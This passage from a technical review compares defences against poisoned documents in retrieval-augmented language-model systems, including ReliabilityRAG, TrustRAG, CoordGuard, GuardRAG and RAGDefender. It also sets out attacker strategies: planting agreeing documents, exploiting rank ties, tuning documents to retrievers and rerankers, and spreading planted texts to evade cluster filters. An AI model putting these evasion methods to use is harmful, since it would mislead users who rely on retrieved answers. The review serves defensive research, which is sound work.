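The most direct failure occurs when the honest documents disagree. Suppose the system retrieves five documents for the mountain question and two are planted, so the poisoned share is 40%. Both planted pages produce the answer "Fuji", while the honest pages produce "Everest", "K2" and "I don't know". The system drops the "I don't know" page. Everest contradicts K2, so the other two honest pages each form a group of one. The two Fuji pages are the largest consistent group, so the model receives only those pages.

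In this example, the contradiction test made no mistakes and k′ was below k/2. The first theorem still does not cover the example, because not all the honest pages were relevant and not all were compatible with each other. The table shows how the outcome depends on the three honest pages.

| Honest answers | Largest honest group | Planted group | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest, Everest, Everest | 3 | 2 | honest |
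| Everest, Everest, K2 | 2 | 2 | depends on rank |
| Everest, Everest, abstain | 2 | 2 | depends on rank |
| Everest, K2, abstain | 1 | 2 | planted |

A plain vote would tie and lose in the same cases, because the planted pages gain from agreeing on one answer under either system. ReliabilityRAG does better than a plain vote when honest answers differ only in wording or detail. It can't reconcile answers that conflict, and questions with several defensible answers have no single consistent majority. Shen notes that the system would then present the view with the highest-ranked support. A later version, Shen suggests, could detect several large groups and either report each view or ask the user what they meant.

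Ties favour an attacker who can get one page to the top of the list. If the two Everest pages rank second and third and the two planted pages rank first and fifth, the planted pair wins, because the system compares each group's highest-ranked page first.

A tie can also occur with a single planted page. If only one of nine honest pages yields an answer, it ties with the planted page, and the defence keeps whichever ranks higher. This may explain part of the six-point drop for GPT-4o-mini when the planted page ranked first.

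Shen replies that high ranks are hard to obtain. Search engines have spent more than two decades defending against people who try to manipulate their rankings, so an attacker who wants a product recommended has to get past those defences before reaching ReliabilityRAG. Low positions are easier to obtain, but rank-based selection works best against poisoned documents there. Xiang and colleagues had left rank out of RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate it, and they and Shen disagree about how often attackers succeed.

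The argument is reasonable for a major search engine, but the experiments do not test it. Google's snippets were often cut short, so the researchers re-sorted them with a program that scores each text's relevance to the question. They then inserted the planted text at chosen ranks instead of ranking it with the other texts. In a private document collection, rank usually measures only similarity to the question, and Zou and colleagues wrote their planted texts to score highly on that measure. Shen recognises that rank may not indicate reliability outside web search and suggests using other information, such as an author's reputation.

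### A majority of document groups

Some defences check for agreement among document vectors instead of answers. They represent each document as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then look for a centre that a few planted points cannot move far.

PRA-RAG, from Tan and colleagues, compares groups of documents. By default, it retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins each group's three document vectors end to end and measures the angle between every two of the resulting long vectors. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of the groups and contains more than half of them. PRA-RAG averages the central group's three document vectors, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the average to the language model in place of the text. For models that accept only text, another model first turns the average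 back into words.

The method depends on most groups being free of planted documents, which is harder to achieve than an honest majority of documents. With one planted document among eight, 35 of the 56 possible groups of three are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the condition fails when just 25% of the documents are poisoned. Larger groups make the condition harder to meet. Among twelve documents, the method tolerates two planted documents with groups of three, but only one with groups of five. When there are too many groups to compare, Tan and colleagues use a random sample of 200.

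An attack can move the selected vector, or centre, only a limited distance. If a ball of radius R around the centre chosen without an attack still contains a majority of groups after any permitted attack, the centre can move by at most 2R. This is because two majorities always overlap, so the balls around the old and new centres share at least one group, which is within R of both centres. Finding the exact centre takes too long, so the practical method uses an approximation, with a bound of 3R.

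This bound limits how far the meaning can shift, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. In the main tests, the average bound under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so many of the bounds would allow a completely different meaning.

The bound also does not ensure that the selected group is clean. A group with two honest documents and one planted one shares two-thirds of its vector with clean groups, so it can lie near the centre. Tan and colleagues write in their main text that they do not assume a strict separation between clean and poisoned documents, but the guarantee of a clean selection in their appendix requires a gap between clean and poisoned groups.

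The test results also show that a defence can resist the attacker without answering correctly. The stated poisoning rate was 20%, which Tan and colleagues rounded down to one document in eight. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, PRA-RAG reduced the attack success rate to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but it answered only 37% of questions correctly, compared with RobustRAG's 56%.

### Finding the centre with a geometric median

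*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes a model's internal state. The model is a separate encoder, which turns text into vectors and does not write the reply. It processes the question alone and then with each document, and the system records the difference. The system then discards the parts of the vector that barely change, shortens unusually long differences, and subtracts the average, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share. What remains should show where the documents differ about the answer.

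The system then finds the geometric median of these remainders, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It scores each document by how much its direction differs from the median's and from its nearest neighbours'. It removes the outliers and gives the language model at most half of the documents, rounded up, starting with those closest to the consensus.

With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions and one planted document in ten, the attack success rate was 4% with this defence, compared with 40% for the undefended system and 11% for RobustRAG. Accuracy under attack was 63%, below RobustRAG's 69%. The defence can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack, as it did from 86% to 72% with Llama-3.1-8B on MS-MARCO, another question-answering benchmark.

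Quan and colleagues prove that the model receives only honest documents if fewer than half of the documents are planted, the honest ones lie close together, and a clear gap separates them from the planted ones. As with ReliabilityRAG, this guarantee covers only the context, so the honest documents could still be mistaken or the model could misread them.

These conditions are hard to meet. Subtracting the average makes the remainders sum to zero, so with one planted document among ten, the centre of the honest remainders is one-ninth as far from zero as the planted remainder. The theorem requires the centre's distance from zero to be more than 1.25 times the distance between the two most different honest documents. The planted remainder must then be more than 11 times as long as the distance between those two documents. An operator cannot check this on a live question without knowing which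 document is planted.

Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that an attacker cannot erase by rewording the text. In their tests, attackers who knew the method but had no access to the encoder raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA only from 8% to 11%. The researchers leave open what would happen if an attacker could query the encoder.

### Why a coordinated half defeats a median

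A geometric median resists outliers because each document pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is. Suppose all the honest documents lie at one point and all the planted ones at another, a distance of one apart. At a distance x from the honest point, the total distance to all the documents is

(k − k′)x + k′(1 − x) = k′ + (k − 2k′)x.

If k′ < k/2, this total is smallest at x = 0, so the median lies on the honest point. If k′ > k/2, the median lies on the planted point. If k′ = k/2, every position between the two points has the same total, so the median doesn't identify either side. No rule that uses only the positions of the points can tell which side is honest in this case, because swapping the honest and planted documents would leave those positions unchanged. Breaking the tie requires other information, such as search rank.

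Honest documents are spread out in practice, so the median becomes less reliable even before half the documents are planted. For k documents, k′ of them planted, Quan and colleagues show that the median's distance from the honest centre is at most k/(k − 2k′) times the widest gap between honest documents. When k = 10, this multiplier is 1.25 with one planted document, 2.5 with three and 5 with four. With five, the denominator is zero and there is no bound.

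If the honest documents are far enough apart, a coordinated minority can put the median exactly on its own answer. In the earlier example, leaving out the page that abstained, two pages name Fuji, one names Everest and one names K2. If these three answers are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two honest pages pull the median away from Fuji in directions 60 degrees apart, with a combined force of √3, or about 1.73. The two Fuji pages hold it there with a force of 2, so it stays on Fuji. If the planted pages had named different mountains, neither alone could have held it in place.

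## The opposing case: close agreement as a sign of attack

Consensus defences fail when the poisoned documents agree with each other more closely than the honest ones do. Several research groups therefore look for the documents that agree most closely and remove them instead of trusting them.

They argue that, for an attack to work, a planted document has to rank among the top k, so its vector must lie close to the question's. It also has to support the same false answer as the other planted documents, so their vectors will probably lie close to one another. Honest pages are not written to meet these requirements, so one may describe the first ascent of Everest, another the geology of the Himalayas and a third how surveyors measure height.

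On this view, planted documents form a tight group near the question, so a filter for irrelevant or isolated documents will remove the wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that removing a tight group eliminated all the planted documents in 73% of attacks, compared with 17% for removing the most isolated documents and 8% for removing the least relevant.

Jiao and colleagues measured the pattern for 900 attacked questions, using three published attacks on three benchmarks. In 896 cases, the planted documents were closer on average to one another than to the honest ones. With the black-box *PoisonedRAG* texts on Natural Questions, the average distance was 0.38 between planted documents and 0.68 between honest ones. Part of that gap probably comes from irrelevant honest pages, which need not resemble each other. The attacks also made grouping likely, since a language model typically wrote several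 versions of one claim and nobody tried to make them less similar.

### TrustRAG: filter the cluster, then consult the model

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *TrustRAG* that voting stops working once planted documents outnumber honest ones. If retrieval returns three planted pages that name Fuji and two honest pages that name Everest, a filter that removes the Fuji group leaves the two that support the right answer.

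TrustRAG's first stage sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each document's vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats. It treats a dense cluster as suspicious. Before removing the cluster, it checks how much wording the documents share, using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common. Planted texts overlap heavily with one another but not with honest texts. If the overlap is low, the cluster may contain one planted page and several honest ones, so the system keeps it for the second stage.

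In the second stage, the language model writes down relevant information from its training. It then compares this with the remaining documents, groups consistent information, and discards what seems irrelevant or malicious. Finally, it bases its answer on either the documents or its training. In one test, the process took about twice as long as an undefended system, while RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long.

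With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions and one planted document, the first stage alone left the attack success rate at 50%. Both stages together reduced it to 9%, with 82% of answers correct. The second stage therefore provided most of the protection, as expected when there is no planted group to find. At a stated poison rate of 100%, the full system still answered 83% of questions correctly, compared with 11% for RobustRAG. With no honest documents for the filter to keep, most of those correct answers must have come from the model's memory.

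### CoordGuard: weighting agreement by relevance

CoordGuard, from Li and colleagues, uses only the documents' positions and does not consult the model's memory. A separate encoder, called the auditor, turns the question and the k retrieved documents into vectors. Let s(i) be the similarity between document i and the question, and S(i, j) the similarity between documents i and j. The affinity of each pair is

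W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(s(i), s(j)).

The minimum lowers the affinity of any pair in which one document matches the question poorly. Two almost identical pages about climbing boots would therefore score low on the mountain question.

Similarities run higher for some questions than for others, so CoordGuard rescales the affinities within each retrieved set:

Z(i, j) = (W(i, j) − median of W) / (MAD of W + ε).

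MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the affinities from their median, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. CoordGuard joins two documents with a line if Z is above 1. Documents that connect to each other, directly or through others, form a component, and every component of at least two documents is a candidate for removal. The score of a component C is

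Φ(C) = D × R × log(1 + |C|),

where D is the average similarity between its documents, R is their average similarity to the question, and |C| is the number of documents. The component with the highest score is the suspect.

In an invented example, the system retrieves three Fuji pages and two Everest pages. Each Fuji page has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the other Fuji pages, so each Fuji pair has an affinity of 0.72. The Everest pages have a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.7 to each other, so their affinity is 0.49. If the median affinity is 0.45 and the MAD is 0.08, Z is about 3.4 for the Fuji pairs and 0.5 for the Everest pair, so only the Fuji pages connect. Their score is 0.9 × 0.8 × log 4, or about 1.0, and removing them leaves the two Everest pages.

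CoordGuard has two modes. The always-filter mode removes the top-scoring component whenever there is one. Since Z compares each pair only with other pairs from the same search, some pair usually stands out even when nothing is poisoned. In the main experiment, this mode acted on 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, and removed about half of the five documents on average. The thresholded mode acts only if the score is unusually high. To set the threshold, the operator runs the system on questions known to be clean and records the scores. If the threshold is set at the 80th percentile of those scores, for example, the filter acts on roughly one clean question in five. Neither mode needs examples of poison or the correct answers.

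### GuardRAG and RAGDefender

GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, retrieves ten documents instead of five before filtering, so that honest evidence is more likely to remain. It drops near-duplicates, then repeatedly merges the closest documents or clusters until the distance between them exceeds a limit. It sets this limit for each question by finding the largest gap in the sorted distances between documents and their nearest neighbours. It scores clusters much as CoordGuard does, by relevance, size and compactness, but removes a cluster only if it contains at least three documents, so a planted pair can pass through.

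*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which first estimates how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the documents into two clusters and finds the five most distinctive words in the whole set. If more than half of the documents each contain more than half of those words, it treats the larger cluster as poisoned. Otherwise, it treats the smaller one as poisoned. It then removes as many documents as that cluster contains, starting with those that appear most often in the most similar pairs. The method needs no extra calls to a language model, but it assumes that the system has retrieved at least one honest document.

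On Natural Questions with GPT-4o and four planted passages for every honest one, RAGDefender had an attack success rate of 3% and an accuracy of 73%, compared with 84% and 18% for RobustRAG. The honest passages in this test were one with the answer and four irrelevant ones, so the filter could not mistakenly delete a group of honest passages that supported the right answer. This favours the method and may explain why Kim and colleagues report in their slides that accuracy fell by no more than 2% on clean data. The slides also mention inconsistent behaviour with more than ten retrieved documents.

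RAGDefender's worked example has the same weakness. Three planted pages each name a different city (Marseille, Strasbourg or Toulouse) as the capital of France. RAGDefender counts them as suspicious because each contains at least two of the words "capital", "France" and "city". The honest page is not counted because it calls Paris "the heart of France" and so contains only one of those words. If it had called Paris the capital city of France, it would have contained all three and been counted as suspicious too.

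### The CoordGuard experiment

Li and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of these filters with consensus defences. They sampled 1,000 Natural Questions queries in each of four runs with different random seeds. For each query, a language model chose one false answer and wrote three short passages supporting it in different words. The researchers added these to 50 honest passages from a keyword search, and the Contriever retriever selected the top five. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote the replies. The table gives attack success over the 3,764 cases in which at least one planted passage reached the top five.

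| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, thresholded | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 19.2% | 16.7% |

All the filters beat the consensus defences against these attacks. Always filtering had by far the lowest attack success rate, but also the lowest clean accuracy. The model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly with no documents, and when nothing was poisoned, retrieval added about 17 percentage points. With always filtering, it added less than four. An operator who expected few attacks would therefore lose most of the benefit of retrieval in normal use.

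The thresholded mode is easier to justify. It cut attack success by more than 40% and lost only 1.3 points of clean accuracy, which could be due to chance. It performed about as well as TrustRAG's first stage, with slightly better clean accuracy and slightly worse attack success. A stricter threshold gave 30.2% clean accuracy and 26.7% attack success, better than TrustRAG's first stage on both.

Li and colleagues compared their method with their own versions of rival defences, some of which were simplified. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG scored identically because both chose the most common short answer in this set-up, so the experiment did not test keyword counting or the detailed contradiction test. Planting three of the five documents also broke the honest-majority assumption, and Li and colleagues accept that their results do not contradict the published guarantees.

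*SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that removes documents clustered too tightly around a centre. Li and colleagues reproduced it instead as a method that keeps the more self-consistent of two clusters, and reported an attack success rate of 40.7%. Their result is therefore only weak evidence of how well removing the tight cluster works.

The controls are more convincing. When the researchers removed the same number of documents at random, attack success was 46.9%, so giving the model less to read does not explain the improvement. Removing the largest component gave an attack success of 14.4%, almost the same as the 13.8% for the full score on the same questions. The defence therefore depends mainly on finding a connected group of relevant documents, and the exact scoring formula matters little.

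Always filtering also reduced attack success with other models and benchmarks, from 52.8% to 14.5% with a Llama model on Natural Questions and from 73.5% to 30.9% with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. All of these models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how much a filter would add for the much larger models in commercial use.

### Honest documents also cluster

CoordGuard's formulas don't take into account whether a claim is true. If three honest pages state that Everest is the highest mountain and the other two pages are about boots, the Everest pages may form the top-scoring component, and the system will then remove the documents needed to answer correctly.

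This lowered clean accuracy on Natural Questions by 13.6 points. In 80% of the cases where always filtering lowered accuracy, the deleted group contained the only passages supporting the answer, and they all came from a single source. Near-duplicates accounted for 1%, so removing copies first would have helped little. On HotpotQA, where the evidence for an answer comes from different articles, clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The loss therefore depends on the questions as well as the filter. It is largest for simple factual questions with closely matching honest pages, which are also the questions on which a consensus defence should do well.

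Jiao and colleagues give an example in which GuardRAG deleted honest passages along with planted ones. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages said Montgomery County and four honest ones said Lehigh County. All nine were so similar that GuardRAG put them in one cluster and deleted it, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory. Jiao and colleagues count such overlap as a limitation of the method. In a clean test, adding honest paraphrases lowered accuracy from 90% to 72%.

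A further experiment casts doubt on whether these filters measure agreement. Li and colleagues made each of the three planted documents support a different false answer, but CoordGuard still found a component for 94% of questions. The documents resembled one another because they all dealt directly with the question, as a good honest page also does. CoordGuard's signal is thus closer to a measure of how similarly documents address a question than to a measure of whether they agree on a suspicious answer.

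Across seven auditors, CoordGuard's score separated attacked questions from clean ones better than chance, but only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.74. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so chance would give 0.5.

How much that matters depends on how common attacks are. In one setting, the thresholded mode acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. If one question in 1,000 were attacked, every 1,000 questions would produce roughly 100 false alarms and an average of about 0.5 correct ones. An operator could not treat an alarm as evidence that someone had planted documents.

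Supporters of filtering can reply that a false alarm does not always produce a wrong answer, because the remaining documents or the model may still supply the right one. The same setting kept clean accuracy at 30.8%, only two points below the undefended system, with an attack success rate of 32.5%. The operator can also choose the false-alarm rate in advance, if future clean questions resemble those used to set the threshold. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold again after any change to the retriever, auditor, collection or k. The procedure gives no corresponding limit on how often attacks succeed.

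### Refilling the gaps

Removing the coalition does not supply a correct document, and always filtering restored the right answer to only 21% of the questions on which the attack had worked. Li and colleagues then filled the empty places with the most relevant documents from lower down the keyword search results. This raised the share of right answers on those questions to 40.2% and reduced the share with the attacker's answer from 12.2% to 8.3%. On clean questions where the filter had deleted an honest group, refilling raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9%, above the undefended system's 21.9%, perhaps because the extra documents contained evidence that the first five lacked.

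These gains depend on the replacements being free of planted passages. The researchers had inserted the planted passages into the list of candidates without adding them to the searchable collection, so none could appear in the lower search results that supplied the replacements. A real attacker's documents would normally be in the collection. When the researchers added the planted passages to it, those written for a question reappeared among its possible replacements about 75% of the time. A system would at least have to exclude the documents it had just deleted, and an attacker who had planted extra documents could still have some at lower ranks.

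Poison did return in two other tests. Refilling from the retriever's own ranking, which contained planted passages, raised attack success to 45.3%. Forcing the deleted passages into the replacement pool also brought the false answer back when the system chose replacements by relevance. A rule that avoided anything resembling the deleted group prevented this, but with clean replacements it recovered only 23.1% of right answers. Honest documents about the same question also resemble the deleted ones, so the rule tended to reject the evidence the system needed.

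### The model's memory as a second source

TrustRAG uses the model's own knowledge to settle conflicts between documents. An attacker who only plants documents cannot change that knowledge, so it is a useful check on well-known facts.

The results of Zhou and colleagues depend heavily on the model's prior knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of their Natural Questions queries without retrieval, so it had a lot of correct knowledge to fall back on. Qwen2.5-7B could answer only 15.5% in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where TrustRAG's second stage lowered attack success by about four points but also lowered clean accuracy by eight. The questions, models and prompts all differed, but the gap in prior knowledge is the most likely reason that the second stage looked essential in the first study and not worth the lost accuracy in the second.

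Memory may not fully explain TrustRAG's results. On HotpotQA, the same Llama model answered 38% of questions correctly without retrieval but 67% with the full defence at a poison rate of 100%. Asking the model to write out its knowledge first may have helped it remember more. Some planted texts also mention the right answer to deny it, as one of the Macungie passages did.

The larger difficulty is that people use retrieval for recent, private or obscure information, which a model is least likely to remember. An attacker can choose a question about such information, and the model may then have no answer or an outdated one that conflicts with honest documents.

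To use memory only when the model is likely to be right, a system needs a way to predict when that is. Li and colleagues first tested an ideal version that had a list of the questions the model could answer, which raised accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 28.2%. When they replaced the list with the model's confidence, or with how consistently it answered the same question five times, accuracy was only about 21.9%. CoordGuard avoids this problem by ignoring memory, and its always-filter mode held attack success to 13.8% on questions that the model could not answer unaided.

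### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows that the system removes tight groups of documents will try to spread the planted ones out. Defenders reply that this can weaken the attack, because a document that moves too far from the others may also move away from the question or support the false answer less clearly.

Several tests at least partly support treating close agreement as a sign of attack. Li and colleagues let an attacker choose among candidate passages to lower CoordGuard's score. Attack success against the always-filter mode rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. A stronger version of the attack, which also selected passages that fooled the model, raised success from 59% to 74% on the undefended system but only to about 23% on the defended one. Kim and colleagues report that an attacker who minimised the similarity between planted passages succeeded only 15% of the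 time against RAGDefender.

The thresholded mode is easier to evade because the attacker only has to get the score below a fixed threshold. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores does the least harm to clean questions, but it is also the easiest setting to evade. There, the attacker reduced the share of attacked questions on which CoordGuard acted from 33% to 13%, and attack success reached 50.5%. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, the same attack did not increase attack success.

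GuardRAG was less effective against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Jiao and colleagues let this attacker write 15 passages and use feedback from the filter to choose the best five. The filter then removed 72% of the planted documents, and attack success was 23%. Against an attacker who only split the five passages into groups of three and two, the filter removed 99%, and attack success was 6%.

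Zhou and colleagues also varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted documents, and attack success against TrustRAG stayed below 10%. But they tested TrustRAG's two stages together, with a model that could answer 70% of the questions from memory, so the result does not show whether the clustering still worked.

*CleanBase* (2026) describes a defence that searches the whole collection for groups of very similar documents before any question arrives. When attackers made their documents less similar to each other, the share of them that the defence missed rose to 20% on average for attackers with limited access and 96% for those with full knowledge. In most cases, though, these attacks succeeded less often than the originals against an undefended system.

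Attackers can also alter genuine documents. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the *PoisonedRAG* texts separated cleanly from honest documents, while altered documents were much harder to distinguish from them. The altered ones may be less precisely aimed at a particular question, which again suggests a trade-off between avoiding detection and steering the answer.

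Nobody has yet shown how far a determined attacker could improve that trade-off. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the documents against the retriever, filter and model together. Their results on adaptive attacks therefore cover only the attacks they tested and, unlike RobustRAG's certificate, give no guarantee against others.

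## How often poisoned documents become the majority of what is retrieved

Defences that count agreeing documents fail once planted documents that agree with one another outnumber the useful honest ones. Xiang and colleagues, who designed RobustRAG, and Li and colleagues, who criticise it, both accept this, but they disagree about how often a search returns such a majority. The measured rates vary widely, mostly with how the planted documents enter the search and how much the attacker knows about it.

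### Before or after the keyword search

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues added the three planted passages to the 50 candidates after the keyword search, so only the second stage, the Contriever retriever, could exclude them. At least one reached the top five for 94.1% of targeted questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

In another experiment, the researchers put the planted passages in the collection itself, so each passage also had to pass the keyword search. The share of questions with at least one planted passage fell to 76.6%, and the share with all three fell to 19.9%.

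| Where the planted passages started | None in the top five | One or two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 candidates | 5.9% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| In the collection | 23.4% | 56.7% | 19.9% |

Placing the poisoned passages in the collection is closer to deployment, because someone who edits a wiki or publishes a web page adds to what the system searches and normally cannot insert a text halfway through the search. The rate could exceed 19.9% in a real attack. The attacker here had only three short, encyclopaedia-style passages per question, and a real one could plant more or write them with the keyword search in mind.

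The change reduced attack success against the consensus defences, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, from 51.2% to 41.7% among questions where at least one planted passage got through. Across all targeted questions, including those where none got through, the attacker's answer appeared roughly a third of the time instead of about half.

Planted passages also tend to be retrieved together. If each passage had the same independent chance of reaching the top five, a 76.6% chance of retrieving at least one would imply only a 6% chance of retrieving all three. The measured figure was more than three times that. Some questions are evidently easier to poison than others, so an operator who knew only the average number of planted passages retrieved would underestimate how often they form a majority.

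The poisoned passages in the collection made up fewer than half of the retrieved documents for 80% of targeted questions. But the honest-majority assumption also requires useful honest documents to outnumber poisoned ones. If one of five retrieved documents is poisoned, at least two of the other four must be useful, and if two are poisoned, all three of the others must be.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system retrieves five passages and each honest one has an independent 30% chance of being useful. The honest-majority assumption, that useful passages outnumber planted ones, would then hold for 35% of questions with one planted passage and 3% of those with two. In practice, useful passages probably cluster on well-covered questions, which would raise the 3%, but a vote over five passages can still tolerate very few planted ones.

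### Larger collections and stricter searches

A bigger collection contains more honest documents to compete with the planted ones, but this only modestly reduces how often a planted document is retrieved. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one document per question, worded to suit a retriever whose parameters the attacker knew. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the planted document reached the top ten for 86.4% of questions. In a collection 210 times larger, with 21 million passages sampled from Wikipedia, it did so for 74.2% of the 1,500 questions tested, a drop of 12 percentage points.

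Knowledge of the retriever mattered more. When Qian added the false claim to a relevant passage without adapting the passage to the retriever, the passage reached the top ten for only 38% of questions. When Qian reused the adapted documents against five other retrievers, including two commercial ones, they reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions, depending on the retriever.

A system can also make its search stricter by combining keyword and vector search, or by adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate document together and scores the match. The table shows how often the planted document was retrieved from a collection of 361,000 passages.

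| Search method | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Keyword and vector search | 68.1% | 79.2% |
| Vector search with reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| Keyword and vector search with reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% |

Larger rerankers reduced the top-ten rate for vector search further, to about 68%. But an attacker who adapted the document to the small reranker as well raised the rate from 73.2% to 79.4%, undoing about half of that reranker's reduction.

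A vote can easily handle one planted document among ten results, but an attacker could plant several. If each had a 74% chance of reaching the top ten, as in the largest collection, the attacker would need to plant about eight to expect a majority of six. But if only three of the ten results were useful, the attacker could expect to match them by planting four.

### Which systems search ranking protects

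The defenders reply that these benchmarks leave out the strongest barrier, which is web search engines' defences against manipulation. In Shen's example, a company that wants its car in the answer to "best selling sedan in the US" must first get its page into the top results, ahead of established sites.

Neither side's experiments test this barrier. Li and colleagues and Qian measured retrieval in offline collections with no site reputation or spam filtering. Xiang and colleagues and Shen added the planted page to Google's results by hand.

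Xiang and colleagues also argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites, but an attacker only needs to match the number of useful pages. If three of ten results are useful, three planted pages would break the honest-majority assumption. They recognise that the number of useful pages varies by question and that, for a fixed number of planted pages, some questions cannot be protected by any defence of this kind. They therefore need to show that attackers rarely match the number of useful pages, which is harder than showing that attackers rarely control the whole list.

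The reply is most convincing for popular questions in open web search. For example, hundreds of established sites name the highest mountain, so an attacker would have to get multiple pages ranked above several of them.

For a niche question on the same search engine, such as one about a small company or a local event, few established pages compete for the top places. Shen expects reliability scores to be fairly even across the results for encyclopaedic questions, but to fall sharply after the first few results for niche ones. A defence that weights pages by those scores then depends on two or three pages, and an attacker who controls one of them has a large share of the total weight.

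A company wiki may rank pages only by how well they match the question, as the benchmarks do, but outsiders cannot write to it. The number of planted documents therefore depends on who has an account, whether anyone reviews changes, and whether the system also indexes emails or uploads from outside.

Human reviewers may miss most planted documents. In a study by Qian, ten annotators with experience in language research rated how suspicious 600 documents seemed. Their combined ratings flagged 14.7% of the fluent planted documents and 7.3% of the honest ones. The annotators were not checking facts, so an expert on the subject might do better.

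Forums and online shops are the hardest case for the ranking argument, because anyone can write there and one person can open several accounts. Sellers also have a motive to edit their product listings to appear in more searches. Votes and account histories are some evidence of reliability, but a system that ranks posts only by similarity doesn't use them.

Even without an attack, many searches return few useful documents. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested four retrievers on two collections in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. On Natural Questions, the retrievers found at least one document labelled as relevant for between 55% and 94% of questions. On FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial texts, the range was 33% to 79%. Some unlabelled documents may also have contained the answer. When a search returns no useful honest document, a single poisoned document is enough to win the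 vote.

### What retrieving more documents does

Three planted documents make up 60% of five retrieved documents, 30% of ten and 15% of twenty. Retrieving more documents therefore looks like an easy way to restore an honest majority, and there is evidence that it works. With three planted documents per question, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 51.2% of the time when Li and colleagues retrieved five documents and 20.5% when they retrieved twenty. The success rate against the undefended system fell much less, from 57.6% to 51.7%. The figures for twenty documents come from a single run, but the drop for RobustRAG is large, and it is what one would expect if attacks succeed with five retrieved documents mainly because the planted ones outnumber the others.

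The top ten documents include the top five, so retrieving a longer list never reduces the number of planted documents. Their share of the list falls only if honest documents fill most of the extra places. In Qian's tests with vector search, the single planted document reached the top five for 76.8% of questions and the top ten for 84.6%. On average it made up about 15% of the top five and 8% of the top ten, so doubling the length of the list nearly halved the planted share.

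A lower share of poisoned documents is useful only if the extra honest documents help to answer the question. The invented example below compares a question about the highest mountain with one about an obscure peak, for which the collection has only two useful pages. The attacker has planted three documents for each question.

| Question | k | Planted (k′) | Useful honest (u) | Irrelevant honest | Poisoned share | u > k′? |
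|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mountain | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | no |
| Highest mountain | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 30% | yes |
| Highest mountain | 20 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 15% | yes |
| Obscure peak | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% | no |
| Obscure peak | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% | no |
| Obscure peak | 20 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 15% | no |

The poisoned share falls equally for both questions, but only the mountain question becomes safe. For the obscure peak, the fifteen irrelevant pages at k = 20 add no votes, so the three planted documents still outnumber the two useful ones.

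The attacker can also plant more documents. A strict majority is three documents out of five, six out of ten or eleven out of twenty. Writing them is easy with a language model, but getting eleven into the top twenty is harder, at least where ranking depends on more than the text. Retrieving more documents therefore makes a well-covered question harder to attack, but it has little effect on an attacker who chooses an obscure one.

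Retrieving more documents also has drawbacks for the defender. RobustRAG has to run twenty prompts for twenty documents. The undefended system answered only 20.4% of clean questions correctly with twenty documents, compared with 32.8% in the main runs with five, perhaps because so much irrelevant text makes a small model less accurate. At k = 20, CoordGuard's always-filter mode had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG, at 10.3%, but it deleted an average of 15.8 of the 20 documents, and its clean accuracy was 12.1%.

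### Removing planted documents before the vote

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two other defences, which change the search so that fewer planted documents reach the vote. Both assume that the attacker has taken a document the retriever would not normally return and added words to make it match the question.

RAGPart reduces the effect of those added words by averaging. It cuts each document into fragments, five in the main tests, and turns each fragment into a vector. It then averages the vectors within each possible group of three fragments. Five fragments give ten groups, so the system runs ten searches, one for each group, and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists. If the added words are in only one fragment, four of the ten groups don't include them, and averaging dilutes them in the other six.

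RAGMask looks directly for the added words. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time and measures how much this weakens the document's match with the question. It deletes any stretch that causes a large drop when hidden, then ranks the documents again and keeps the best.

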